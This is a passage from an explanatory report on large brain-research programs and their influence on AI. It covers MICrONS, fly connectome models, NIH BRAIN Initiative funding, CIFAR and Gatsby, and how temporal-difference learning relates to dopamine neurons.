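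The digital twin also contained information about anatomy. Stanford Medicine (2025) reported that the twin of one mouse predicted the locations and types of thousands of neurons and the connections between them, and that the researchers checked these predictions against electron microscope images. The twin itself had never been trained on anatomical data, as The Debrief emphasized, but a second, simple program had to learn from labeled examples which lists of weights went with which type of cell. That program's predictions were well above chance but far from perfect.

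Researchers can use the twin to try millions of pictures on simulated neurons in hours and keep the interesting ones for an experiment. They can't check the results in the MICrONS mouse, because it had to die before anyone could map its cortex. Ruohan Zhang, in the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain*, reserves the term "digital twin" for a model of a specific individual that stays connected to the living brain through new data. The MICrONS model doesn't meet that definition.

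A more important limit is that the twin's internal connections are not copied from the mouse's brain. Its core is an ordinary artificial network that engineers designed to predict well. Researchers used the wiring map to test the twin rather than to build it, so its predictions would have been just as good without the map. Researchers also can't use the twin to learn what the mouse wanted, because the mouse had no task or reward, and the model's only information about its inner state came from its running speed and pupils.

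### Which algorithm came out of it?

No machine learning algorithm seems to have come from the MICrONS wiring diagram. The program did support machine learning research, and two results come closest to this.

PredNet is a neural network that learns by predicting the next frame of a video. Lotter, Kreiman and Cox at Harvard published it in 2016 with MICrONS funding, years before the map existed. It was based on an older theory that each level of the cortex predicts the activity of the level below and passes on only the errors.

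In *Learning from brains how to regularize machines* (2019), Li, Brendel and colleagues used recordings from mice to train networks that recognize images. They added a second term to the usual error:

error to reduce = mistakes in naming the images + λ × difference from the mouse

The difference is large if the network treats two pictures as similar while the mouse's neurons respond to them very differently, or the reverse. λ sets how much this difference counts. Networks trained this way coped better with noisy pictures. This was a transfer from brain to machine, but it used the recordings rather than the connections, and leading AI systems are not known to use the method.

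The clearest finding about the wiring is that neurons with similar responses connect more often than chance would predict, even between different areas of the visual cortex. Ding, Fahey and colleagues reported it alongside the map in 2025. They also trained a recurrent artificial network on a simple classification task and found that it developed the same tendency without being instructed to. Removing connections between similar units hurt the network's performance more than removing random connections. This suggests why the pattern is useful to a mouse, but it is less useful to engineers because their networks already develop it through training.

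IARPA had asked for better algorithms within about five years of the program's start, and by that standard MICrONS failed. Its defenders can reasonably reply that basic research often takes a long time to produce results, though the dataset has been public since 2021. Large models trained on enormous amounts of text and images became able to learn a new category from a few examples, which reduced the weakness that had motivated the program without drawing on research into cortical circuits.

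MICrONS did much better at producing work that outside researchers used. Its software for tracing neurons and correcting errors in the tracings became a basis for other brain maps, including the fruit fly's. The program also has a strong claim to credit for its results, because no other funder was paying to both record and map the same cubic millimeter of cortex.

### The fly, where wiring helped

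Skeptics about brain maps often mention a roundworm with 302 neurons. Researchers published its wiring diagram in 1986, but critics quoted in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (Schons, 2025) complain that there is still no convincing digital worm. Newsome said neuroscientists still disagree about whether they need to map every synapse or only the general patterns of connection.

Electron microscopy shows the shape of a synapse but not its chemistry. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* explains that different receptor proteins look alike in the images. A map can therefore show that neuron A connects to neuron B through twelve synapses, but not how strong those synapses are. Two groups working on fruit flies found ways to supply this missing information.

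Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) described the first in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*. They used connection data for 64 types of neuron that help the fly detect motion, mostly from partial maps made at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia campus. Their model set the strength of each connection as follows:

strength = (+1 or −1) × number of synapses × s

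The sign is plus if the sending neuron excites the receiving neuron and minus if it inhibits that neuron. The number of synapses comes from the map, and s is unknown but the same for every connection between the same two types of neuron. Suppose neuron A excites B through 12 synapses with an s of 0.02, and neuron C inhibits B through 5 synapses with an s of 0.05. The strengths are 0.24 and −0.25, so B barely responds when A and C are both active.

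Because neurons of the same type share their settings, the model had only 734 unknown numbers for its more than 45,000 neurons and 1.5 million connections. The researchers found these numbers by using backpropagation to train the model to judge the direction of motion in film clips, without showing it any recordings from flies. When they compared the model with 26 published studies, its neurons largely responded as the real ones do. For example, the cell types that detect motion in a particular direction in flies also did so in the model.

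This is the best evidence that a wiring diagram can help predict what neurons do. But the method worked because the researchers already knew what the circuit was for. If they had trained the same wiring to recognize faces, they would have found different values of s and probably made worse predictions. Nobody can name a single task for a cubic millimeter of mouse cortex, which also receives most of its input from elsewhere. Lappalainen and colleagues also showed in simulations that the method works best in sparsely connected networks.

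The second group used no training. In October 2024 the FlyWire Consortium published a map of a whole adult fly brain, with 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) turned an earlier version of the map into a spiking network with simple neurons like those on neuromorphic chips. They used the chemical each neuron releases to estimate whether it excites or inhibits other neurons, and gave all synapses the same basic strength. When they activated the neurons that taste sugar, the activity spread to the neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. The model also correctly predicted many of the intermediate neurons a fly needs to start feeding.

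A circuit that links sugar to eating comes closer to a drive than anything in MICrONS, but the model does not include hunger. A starved fly will extend its mouthparts for much weaker sugar than a fed one, largely because hormones and similar chemicals change how its neurons respond. Electron microscope images do not show these effects, so researchers need chemistry and behavior as well as the map to explain why sugar matters more to the fly at some times than at others.

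The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Bridging Brains and AI* mentions that engineers already use the FlyWire map in neuromorphic computing. Muir (2026) reported the view at the Allen Institute that scientists could re-create the brain function of a small animal within several years (*How far are we from a human brain simulation*). That looks plausible for some of a fly's reflexes, but a convincing simulation of a worm would be a good test of whether the rest of brain function can be re-created.

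### What the NIH staff study found

The most detailed evaluation of the BRAIN Initiative covers its circuits programs from 2014 to 2023. When Bader and colleagues first published it in April 2025, they compared the programs' papers only with typical papers on the same topics. The journal *eLife* called the evidence "incomplete" because it lacked a comparison group of other grants. One reviewer explained that competitively funded work is likely to have more impact than the average paper, whoever funds it. That version did include matched NIH awards, but used them only to compare spending.

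The final version, *The NIH BRAIN Initiative’s impacts in systems and computational neuroscience* (Bader, Bingham and colleagues, 2025), adds a comparison with 127 ordinary NIH research grants. *eLife* then changed its verdict to "convincing". The table gives medians, except in the last column, which divides the median citations by the average cost of an award. The relative citation ratio compares a paper's citations with those of other papers on its topic from the same year, and 1 is typical.

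| Type of award | Papers per award | Citations per award | Relative citation ratio | Citations per $1 million, as published | Citations per $1 million, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRAIN, large teams | 25 | 669 | 2.6 | 195 | About 52 |
| BRAIN, exploratory teams | 9 | 132 | 1.5 | 38 | About 44 |
| BRAIN, small projects | 4 | 48 | 1.7 | 14 | About 21 |
| Ordinary NIH grants | 9 | 191 | 1.1 | 117 | – |

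The recalculation is necessary because the published figures for citations per dollar appear to contain an error. For all seven BRAIN programs in the study, they equal the citations per award divided by about 3.43, as if every award had cost $3.43 million. But the 22 large team awards cost $280.7 million, or about $12.8 million each, which works out to about 52 citations per million dollars, less than half the figure for the ordinary grants. Bader and colleagues' own data therefore do not support their conclusion that the programs were "fiscally efficient".

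The initiative looks better on the relative citation ratio. Papers from every BRAIN program scored higher than papers from ordinary grants, and those from the large teams scored much higher. One reviewer doubted that the ratio was a useful measure, but unlike raw citation counts, it corrects for a paper's age. Some of the BRAIN awards were only a year or two old, so their citations will grow. The initiative most likely funded unusually influential papers at a high cost. Some of the money went to equipment, shared data and training, which citations measure poorly.

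Bader and colleagues also found that 59 percent of the exploratory team projects went on to win larger grants. On a similar measure, the rate was 95 percent for a joint computational neuroscience program of the NIH and the National Science Foundation. Both figures are weak evidence of scientific progress, since a team can win grants without discovering much.

### A NeuroAI workshop and a shrinking budget

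By November 2024 AI had become more prominent in the initiative, which held a two-day workshop that month on NeuroAI, the use of brain science to improve AI and of AI to study brains. NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN NeuroAI Workshop Meeting Summary* (2024) lists 193 people in the room and 1,749 online from 48 countries. Speakers asked for maps that show how connections change over time. Participants thought digital twins were more promising as a source of hypotheses than as complete theories of the brain. Aditya Nair of Caltech won first prize for a poster. He had used machine learning to find neural mechanisms of aggression, a topic closer to the origin of motives than anything in the four main sessions.

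The case for brain-like computers was less careful. In its blog post on the workshop, the NIH wrote that neuromorphic chips save energy because they process millions of signals at once, whereas AI models work in sequence. But the GPUs that run AI models also do thousands of calculations at once. John Ngai, the initiative's director, was more cautious. According to the post's summary of his closing remarks, he described NeuroAI as still in its infancy.

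Representatives of the Departments of Energy and Defense, the National Science Foundation and two private foundations described what they might support. The summary includes no funding commitments, and the initiative does not appear to have started a large NeuroAI program since then. The staff study's figures imply that the initiative's total budget was about $680 million in 2023. The budget fell by $278 million, or about 40 percent, in 2024, according to Miller, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *The BRAIN Initiative*.

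Lawmakers had partly scheduled this cut years earlier in the 21st Century Cures Act, which provided much of the initiative's money and fixed the amount for each year. That amount fell sharply in 2024, and Congress did not raise the initiative's regular funding to make up for it. Miller and colleagues warned that when the act's money ended in 2026, the initiative would be left with about a third of its peak budget unless Congress acted. The initiative had already stopped taking new applications for its main program of small circuits projects. The NIH also canceled a call for a data center to serve BRAIN CONNECTS, its network for mapping the wiring of entire brains, according to a notice from the NIH BRAIN Initiative.

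Applicants now have less time as well. On August 31, 2026, the NIH announced the Integrated BRAIN Circuits Program, which offers teams of three to six investigators around $1 million a year, and gave them 38 days to apply. "A month is crazy," a former grant recipient told The Transmitter for *Incredible shrinking grant deadlines at the BRAIN Initiative* (2026). Such a short deadline favors existing teams with a plan ready, which will make it harder to show that the initiative's money brought together people who would not otherwise have collaborated.

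### Stanford's private digital brain

While the public budget shrank, private donors paid for a new attempt at a digital twin, this time of the human brain. Stanford University announced its Digital Brain Project on November 2, 2026. The researchers plan to collect about 14,000 hours of brain imaging over five years from roughly 100 people, or about 140 hours per person, as The Transmitter reported in *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The donors are the investor Mark Stevens and his wife Mary, with further money from the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai. Stanford would not disclose the sum.

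Nobody can slice and map a whole human brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that imaging one with electron microscopes would take about 190,000 microscope-years and cost on the order of $100 billion. The Stanford project will instead scan volunteers from outside the skull with two methods. Magnetic resonance imaging measures changes in blood flow to within about a millimeter, but blood flow responds slowly. Magnetoencephalography detects the brain's magnetic fields within milliseconds, but locates their source less precisely. In the first of ten planned campaigns, volunteers will watch and listen to scenes, make memory judgments and describe what they experienced. The researchers will scan them with one method and then the other, and train a single model on both sets of data.

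Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) goes further and proposes that such a model could provide more detail than either method, "rivaling what would be possible with invasive recordings". There is strong reason to doubt this hypothesis, because very different firing patterns among the tens of thousands of neurons in a cubic millimeter of human cortex can produce the same blood flow and magnetic field. The model would have to select among those patterns based on its design and whatever it learned from behavior.

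The project plans to test the model on conditions kept out of training and on other groups' data, and to compare it with simpler models. These are good tests of whether the model can predict a scan. Checking whether it is right about neurons would require recordings from inside the brain, perhaps from patients who have electrodes implanted for medical reasons. The project has promised to release its data and models freely, so outside scientists could run that test.

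This kind of model could eventually be better than the mouse twin for studying goals, because people can report what they want. The first campaign covers attention, memory and language. An experiment on motives would need volunteers with something to gain or lose.

### The AI branch of the China Brain Project

China made AI an official part of its brain program from the start. Its planners describe the program as one body with two wings. The body is research on how the brain produces cognition, and the wings are work on brain disease and brain-inspired AI. The first main funding call, in 2021, offered a little over 3 billion yuan (about $490 million) for all three.

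The most visible results in China's brain-inspired AI are chips. In August 2025 Zhejiang University presented Darwin Monkey, a neuromorphic computer with 960 chips and more than 2 billion neurons, which overtook Intel's Hala Point as the largest such machine. The work began well before the main grants, as the university's first Darwin chip dates from 2015. Also in 2025, the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain, a family of language models that can encode their internal signals as pulses. Its developers made it by converting Alibaba's Qwen, a conventional language model, rather than deriving it from a brain map.

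## Small, long-running research networks as a comparison

The Human Brain Project spent about €61 million a year for ten years. In 2004, CIFAR, a Canadian non-profit research institute, set aside about C$10 million (roughly €7 million) for a ten-year program on artificial neural networks, which most computer scientists then regarded as a dead end. Three of the program's members later shared the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and nearly all current AI uses networks of the kind they worked on. It is an open question whether the large programs would have done better with less money and more patience.

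### What CIFAR paid for

Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed the Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception program with several colleagues and directed it for its first ten years. According to *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024), the proposal was for members to work out how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to use this to build machines that learn in similar ways to people.

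Scientists could join only by invitation. *Meet the Man Google Hired to Make AI a Reality* (2014) describes a hand-picked group of computer scientists, biologists, electrical engineers, neuroscientists, physicists and psychologists. Early members included Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Sebastian Seung, who later helped lead the Princeton part of MICrONS.

According to a 2017 evaluation by Canada's innovation department (ISED), members of CIFAR's networks stay at their own universities and typically meet two or three times a year, with invited guests. CIFAR organizes the meetings and gives members some research money. After five years, a panel of outside scientists reviews the program and CIFAR decides whether to continue it. CIFAR has renewed the program now called Learning in Machines & Brains four times, most recently in 2025.

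CIFAR's members largely decide what to work on between reviews, whereas the Human Brain Project tied its 2015 call for research to its own computing platforms. CIFAR also offers up to C$50,000 for risky joint projects. In a survey for a later evaluation (ISED, 2022), 46 of 58 members who had also received federal grants called CIFAR very efficient at letting research change direction, compared with those grants.

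CIFAR spent about C$5.5 million on the program between 2016 and 2021, or just under C$1 million a year. A proportional share of the support costs for all its research programs would add about a third. These sums are small partly because other funders paid for most of the research. Canada's research councils covered salaries and equipment, and 51 of the 58 surveyed members based in Canada also had council money. The C$10 million was therefore the cost of bringing the group together, not of developing deep learning, the training of networks with many layers. The Human Brain Project also had to pay for staff and machines.

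The program also trained newcomers. Its first summer school, in 2005, had 28 participants. In 2020 the school received 1,200 applications for 300 places, and by 2024 it had more than 2,700 alumni.

### The papers that CIFAR lists

CIFAR's *Learning in Machines & Brains* lists five papers from 2006 to 2015. In the first, Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh trained a network with many layers one layer at a time. Such networks had been hard to train because the corrections that backpropagation sends backwards often became too weak to be useful before reaching the first layers.

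1. The first layer receives images of handwritten digits, without labels, and adjusts its weights until it can roughly regenerate the images from its own activity.
2. The researchers fix those weights, and the second layer learns to regenerate the activity of the first.
3. They add further layers in the same way.
4. They use labeled images to adjust the whole network.

The finished network misread 1.25 percent of the test digits. The support vector machine, the most popular method of the time, misread 1.4 percent when it also had no built-in knowledge of images. The improvement was small, but it showed that deep networks could compete. Bengio's group published a related method the same year.

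Researchers soon found that they didn't need to train layers separately. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, outside the CIFAR program, trained large networks on the same digits with ordinary backpropagation. They used a graphics card and many slightly distorted copies of the training images, and reduced the error to 0.35 percent. Hinton and his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever also used backpropagation, with two graphics cards and 1.2 million labeled photographs, to train the network that won the 2012 image-recognition competition.

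Deep Dojo's *A Firsthand History of Deep Learning* quotes Hinton attributing deep learning's revival to "better hardware and more data and a slight improvement in the techniques". The hardware was Nvidia's graphics cards, developed mainly for video games, and the data were photographs from ImageNet, a collection organized by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. None of the programs joining brain science and AI supplied the cards or the photographs.

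Another paper on CIFAR's list, from 2013, reported an error rate of 17.7 percent on the TIMIT speech recordings, a record low at the time. It used a kind of network that Sepp Hochreiter and Schmidhuber had described in 1997. Alex Graves, the paper's first author, had studied with Schmidhuber before he came to Toronto. CIFAR's members were therefore contributing to a wider field that would have made progress without them, though probably more slowly.

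The 2022 survey gives a rough idea of how much CIFAR's money mattered. Among members of all its programs, 24 percent said their research would not have happened without CIFAR, and 63 percent said it might have happened but would have suffered in scope, quality or timing. Only 30 percent of the people approached replied, and those who did had benefited from the money. ISED also warned that the effect of federal money was hard to isolate because there were other funders.

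CIFAR's best claim to credit is that it kept a group of able people in contact when their subject was unpopular, and that they trained the students who took it further. CIFAR's members helped build machines that learn, which was half of their aim, and succeeded more than almost anyone expected in 2004. They did not find out how the brain learns to see. The original program was about perception, so they did not set out to explain goals or values.

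### The Gatsby Unit and DeepMind

Before the CIFAR program, Hinton had founded the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London. It opened in 1998 with £10 million over ten years from the Gatsby Foundation, a charity set up by David Sainsbury, who was Britain's science minister that year. Times Higher Education reported that the unit would employ 100 scientists. According to Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit*, it has five faculty members, about ten postdoctoral researchers and about fifteen students. They all work in one building, unlike CIFAR's members.

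The Gatsby Charitable Foundation's *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit* quotes the unit's original aim, which was to build "neurobiologically realistic and computationally sound models" of how the brain computes. The unit's best-known work in this area is on reinforcement learning. Peter Dayan, already known for his work on dopamine, took over when Hinton returned to Toronto in 2001. In 2005 he, Nathaniel Daw and Yael Niv proposed an explanation of why animals sometimes plan and sometimes act from habit.

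In their model, two systems estimate the learned value of the same action. One predicts the action's likely consequences, while the other, the habit system, relies on how much reward the action has brought before. The system with the more certain estimate controls behavior. After long training, a rat's habit system has had so much practice that it usually takes control, so the rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. The model explains when a change in what the animal wants will affect its behavior, but not why it wanted the food.

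The Sainsbury Family Charitable Trusts credit Hinton with dramatically advancing deep learning at the Gatsby unit. That is generous for a stay of about three years, but it has some basis. While there, he developed contrastive divergence, a shortcut for training a single layer, and the 2006 paper on deep networks relied on it. Osindero, who co-wrote that paper, had earned his doctorate at the unit. Gatsby and CIFAR shared a founder and some of the same work, so they don't count as two independent successes.

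Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg met at the Gatsby Unit, and in 2010 they founded the AI company DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman. DeepMind first became famous for a program that learned to play Atari games using a deep network and Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning that Christopher Watkins introduced in his 1989 thesis. In 1992 Watkins and Dayan proved that Q-learning eventually finds the best actions if the learner keeps trying all of them and stores a separate value for each.

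The unit can reasonably claim credit for the meeting, but much less for the company's later results. Private investors and then Google paid for DeepMind, and Legg had already written a thesis on superintelligent machines before he came to London. Still, neuroscientists and machine learning researchers talked every day at the unit, which made it a likely place for such a meeting, and there were few places like it in 1998.

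### Networks in Massachusetts and Japan

In 2013 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) began funding the Center for Brains, Minds and Machines (CBMM), based at MIT with Harvard as its main partner. The center received about $25 million for its first five years, and the NSF then funded a second term. Tomaso Poggio, who studies vision in brains and computers, led the center. It aimed to explain human intelligence and reproduce it in machines.

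One of its best-known results, by Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum in 2015, was a program that could learn a new handwritten character from a single example. The program treated each character as a sequence of pen strokes. Given one example of an unfamiliar character, it inferred how someone might have drawn it, then looked for another drawing that the same strokes could have produced. When choosing among 20 characters, it was wrong 3.3 percent of the time, compared with 4.5 percent for people and 8 percent for the best deep network in the comparison.

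MICrONS was meant to derive this ability from the wiring of the cortex. Lake and colleagues achieved it for handwritten characters by using a theory of how people think about drawing. But they had to build in the idea of a pen stroke, and their method has not become part of the leading AI systems.

CBMM also supported a study closer to the question of values. In 2017 Shari Liu and colleagues showed ten-month-old babies a cartoon character that would jump a higher barrier to reach one friend than another. When the character could then choose freely between the two, the babies looked longer if it went to the friend it had worked less hard to reach, which suggests surprise. Babies apparently infer how much someone values a goal from how hard that person will work to reach it. The experiment is good evidence about how people recognize what others care about, but it did not test how the babies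 came to care about things themselves.

Kenji Doya, who ran the Cyber Rodent project, led Japan's program on AI and brain science from 2016 to 2021. Government grants of this type normally paid at most about 300 million yen a year, so the program probably received no more than 1.5 billion yen (about $14 million). Its researchers held an international symposium in 2020 and contributed to a special journal issue on the two fields. No widely used AI method is known to have come from it.

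During those years, Doya's group reported an experiment on patience in mice. The mice had to keep their noses in a hole while they waited for food that didn't always come. When the researchers activated neurons that release the brain chemical serotonin, the mice waited longer if food came in three out of four trials, but not if it came in half of them. Serotonin therefore seems to affect how long an animal pursues a reward it expects.

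| Network | Period | Money | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR's program | 2004 to 2014 | About C$10 million | About C$1 million |
| Gatsby Unit | 1998 to 2008 | £10 million | £1 million |
| CBMM, first term | 2013 to 2018 | About $25 million | About $5 million |
| Japan's AI and brain science program | 2016 to 2021 | Probably at most 1.5 billion yen | At most about 300 million yen |
| Human Brain Project, for comparison | 2013 to 2023 | €607 million | About €61 million |

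CBMM and the Japanese program cost more per year than CIFAR's program and produced respectable science, but they had far less effect on AI. So being small and lasting for years is not enough for a program to have a large effect on the field. CIFAR's group also worked on a method that was about to benefit from much faster chips and much larger collections of data.

### Did AI's major advances come from neuroscience?

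Supporters of such programs often argue that brain science has helped AI advance before. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) write that "the major leaps in artificial intelligence (AI) share a common origin: neuroscience." They say that the first artificial neurons, convolutional networks and attention each came from a specific finding about the brain. They also count reinforcement learning among AI's major advances, but don't trace its origin. Their paper grew out of a workshop of about 70 researchers and program managers, and they use this history to argue for a new research program.

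Convolutional networks fit the claim well. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from neurons in the visual cortex of cats. Some, which they called simple cells, responded to an edge at one angle in one place. Others, which they called complex cells, responded to an edge at one angle anywhere in a small area. Hubel and Wiesel suggested that each complex cell combines signals from several simple cells.

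A row of five pixels can show how a network copies this. Suppose the row is 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, where 0 is dark and 1 is bright. A unit with the weights −1 and +1 subtracts the left pixel of a neighboring pair from the right one. Copies of this unit along the row give 0, 1, 0, 0, where the 1 marks the change from dark to bright. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the output becomes 0, 0, 1, 0. A second kind of unit outputs the largest of these numbers, which is 1 in both cases, so it detects the edge wherever it is.

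In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima, who worked for Japan's public broadcaster, built a network with alternating layers of S-cells and C-cells, which he named after Hubel and Wiesel's simple and complex cells. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a related network by backpropagation to read handwritten zip codes. Many of its units shared weights, so its 64,660 connections needed only 9,760 adjustable numbers. It misread 5 percent of the test digits.

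The basic arrangement came from the cat's brain, but the use of identical connections for distant neurons did not, since a brain has no known way to keep such synapses identical. Backpropagation came from mathematics. When Hinton and two colleagues popularized it in 1986, they wrote that it was "not a plausible model of learning in brains". Backpropagation is probably the most important single method in modern AI, and it is missing from Zador and colleagues' history.

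Reinforcement learning owes more to psychology and engineering than to neuroscience, and two of its early contributors used no brain recordings. Around 1900 the psychologist Edward Thorndike put cats in latched boxes and found that they gradually learned to repeat whatever had let them out. In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman worked out how to choose a series of actions by calculating the future reward available from each situation.

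Richard Sutton's 1988 paper on learning to predict built on models of animal learning that he had developed with Andrew Barto. He described a weather forecaster who predicts every day whether it will rain on Saturday. If the chance rises from 50 percent on Thursday to 75 percent on Friday, the forecaster can learn that Thursday's estimate was probably too low without waiting for Saturday. The brain scientist Harry Klopf had influenced Sutton and Barto with his speculation that single neurons seek something like pleasure. Neuroscientists later used Sutton's method to explain dopamine, so the clearest transfer here was from AI to brain science.

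**Attention** in transformers, the networks behind today's language models, has the weakest connection to the brain. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio introduced the method for translation in 2014. Earlier networks compressed a whole sentence into one list of numbers before translating it, and did badly on long sentences. The new network could use every word of the original and give more weight to the relevant ones. Bahdanau later recalled thinking of how his eyes moved between two texts during translation exercises at school, and that Bengio suggested the word "attention" late in the writing of the paper.

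In 2017 Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, mostly at Google, built the transformer almost entirely from this method, mainly because it could process all the words of a text at once on parallel chips. For each pair of words, the network calculates a score and turns the scores into weights:

score = (q · k) ÷ √d

weight of word i = e^(score i) ÷ (e^(score 1) + e^(score 2) + …)

Here q is a list of d numbers calculated from the word the network is working on, and k is a list calculated from the other word. The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. For example, in the sentence "She took the roll from the oven and ate it", the scores for "it" might be 2 for "roll" and 0 for "oven". If we ignore the other words, the weights are 7.39 ÷ 8.39, or 0.88, for "roll" and 0.12 for "oven". The network then represents "it" mostly with information from "roll".

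Zador and colleagues connect the transformer's attention mechanism to the principle that the brain gives its limited processing resources to what is relevant. But a standard transformer doesn't save resources this way. For a 1,000-word text, it calculates a million scores, including those for words that turn out not to matter. In 2010 Hugo Larochelle and Hinton copied the brain's selectiveness more directly, with a network that processed an image through a series of small glimpses, like a moving eye. The transformer, though, developed mainly from work on translation, and its inventors did not need a finding about the cortex.

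Brain science supplied the starting point for artificial neurons and the basic layout of convolutional networks. These are considerable contributions, but they do not account for all the major advances. The findings that mattered came from ordinary laboratories decades before these programs existed, so they are better evidence for funding basic neuroscience than for funding large joint projects.

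CIFAR has a stronger connection to this history than neuroscience does. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio thanked CIFAR for support in their 2014 paper. LeCun began working on convolutional networks as a postdoctoral researcher with Hinton in Toronto, when CIFAR was already supporting Hinton through an earlier program. CIFAR helped AI mainly by backing good AI researchers, even when their ideas had little to do with brains.

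### The networks that nobody remembers

People talk about CIFAR's program because it succeeded. Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams* calls it the institute's most notable success, and CIFAR ran 18 research programs between 2016 and 2021 alone. If each had only a 5 percent chance of starting something as important as deep learning, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95¹⁸, or about 60 percent. Someone who looked only at the successful program would conclude that the funding method worked extremely well, even though it would fail 19 times out of 20.

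Failed networks leave few traces, so nobody can count them properly. Memories for Life, the small network that grew out of the Foresight project, is one that had no visible influence on AI. A fair test would compare the results of all the networks that funders started in a given year, such as 2004, with those of the large programs, but no such study is known.

Even allowing for survivorship, small networks cost far less. CIFAR spent about C$79 million on all its research programs from 2016 to 2021, less than a tenth of the Human Brain Project's cost. With the Human Brain Project's budget, a funder could have paid for many small networks, accepted that most would achieve little, and still had most of the money left. That money would have been needed, though, because someone also has to pay the members' salaries and buy their equipment.

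## How brains learn what is worth pursuing, and who paid for the findings

Neuroscientists can explain fairly well how an animal comes to look forward to a sound or place that once meant nothing to it. Their explanation combines Richard Sutton's method of learning to predict with recordings from neurons that release the brain chemical dopamine. It is the best-supported account of how brains learn value, though researchers still dispute parts of it. Some of the large programs may have helped produce it, although none set out to do so.

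### Temporal-difference learning

Sutton's weather forecaster could correct Thursday's estimate of rain on Saturday as soon as Friday's estimate was ready. *Temporal-difference learning* applies this idea to reward. The learner gives each situation a learned value, V. Whenever it moves from one situation to the next, it calculates an error:

error = reward + γ × V(next) − V(current)

Here γ again makes later rewards count for less. The learner then corrects the old value by a fraction of the error:

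new V(current) = old V(current) + α × error

The fraction α is the learning rate. A small α keeps one unusual outcome from changing the value much, while a large one lets the learner adapt quickly.

Suppose a monkey hears a tone and then gets a drop of juice. The juice is a reward of 1, the learning rate α is 0.5, and the discount factor γ is 1, which means no discount. Nothing of value follows the juice. On the first trial the tone has no value, so the error at the juice is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the tone's value rises to 0.5. On the second trial the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the tone's value rises to 0.75.

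| Trial | Error when the tone sounds | Error at the time of the juice | Value of the tone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.999 |
| 11, with no juice | 0.999 | −0.999 | 0.5 |

With training, the positive error moves from the juice to the tone, because the monkey can't tell when the tone will sound and expects almost nothing until it does. After the tone the monkey expects juice, so if none arrives, the error is close to −1.

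Value can also spread to earlier cues. If a light starts to come on just before the tone, the first change from light to tone produces an error of about 1 and gives the light a value of 0.5, before any juice arrives on that trial. Similarly, the woman with the roll might come to enjoy turning into the bakery's street, and later she might come to enjoy leaving the station.

### Dopamine neurons in monkeys

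In the late 1980s and 1990s, Wolfram Schultz's laboratory in Fribourg, Switzerland, recorded from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. An unexpected drop of juice made these neurons fire a short burst of pulses. Once a monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired at the signal and hardly reacted to the juice. When the expected juice didn't come, the neurons briefly fell silent at about the time it was due.

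Read Montague, Peter Dayan and Terry Sejnowski recognized the pattern, and in 1996 they published a model in which dopamine neurons signal the temporal-difference error. The next year, Schultz, Dayan and Montague presented the theory together with the recordings in *Science*. Many dopamine neurons send fibers to the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that helps select actions. In the theory, a burst of dopamine there strengthens recently active synapses, and a pause weakens them.

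The review *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates* cites two dozen monkey studies in support of reward prediction errors. One of the most demanding tests used a task with several steps, in which the total reward still to come peaked in the middle. According to *Updating dopamine reward signals*, the activity of dopamine neurons closely followed the difference between that total and what the monkey had expected a moment earlier. Neurons that merely responded to pleasant things would not have shown this pattern.

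Recordings alone can't show that the bursts cause learning, so in 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested this in rats that already knew a tone meant sugar water. When the researchers added a light to the tone, the rats learned little about the light, because the tone already predicted the sugar and there was no prediction error. But when the researchers artificially activated dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, the rats did learn about the light, evidently because the artificial burst acted as a prediction error.

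The pattern is clearer in averages than in single neurons. In the rat recordings reported in *Expectancy-related changes in firing of dopamine neurons depend on hippocampus*, only 13 of 44 neurons changed their firing significantly when an unexpected reward arrived, and only 7 did when an expected reward failed to arrive, but the group's average firing changed in the predicted direction in both cases.

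### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

The theory of the 1990s implied that all dopamine neurons send essentially the same error. By 2017, researchers at DeepMind had improved artificial learners by making them predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average. In *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (2020), Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues asked whether brains do this too.

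Their method changes temporal-difference learning by giving each predictor two learning rates, α⁺ for positive errors and α⁻ for negative ones, with a balance that differs from predictor to predictor. Suppose a tone leads equally often to no juice or to 10 drops. A predictor with equal rates settles around the average, 5. If α⁺ is three times α⁻, the predictor settles around 7.5, because a positive error of 2.5 with triple weight balances a negative error of 7.5. If α⁻ is three times α⁺, it settles around 2.5.

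If another tone always brings 5 drops, all three predictors settle at 5. Together they can therefore distinguish a gamble from a sure thing, which an average can't do. If 5 drops follow the gamble's tone, the optimistic predictor has predicted too much and the pessimistic one too little.

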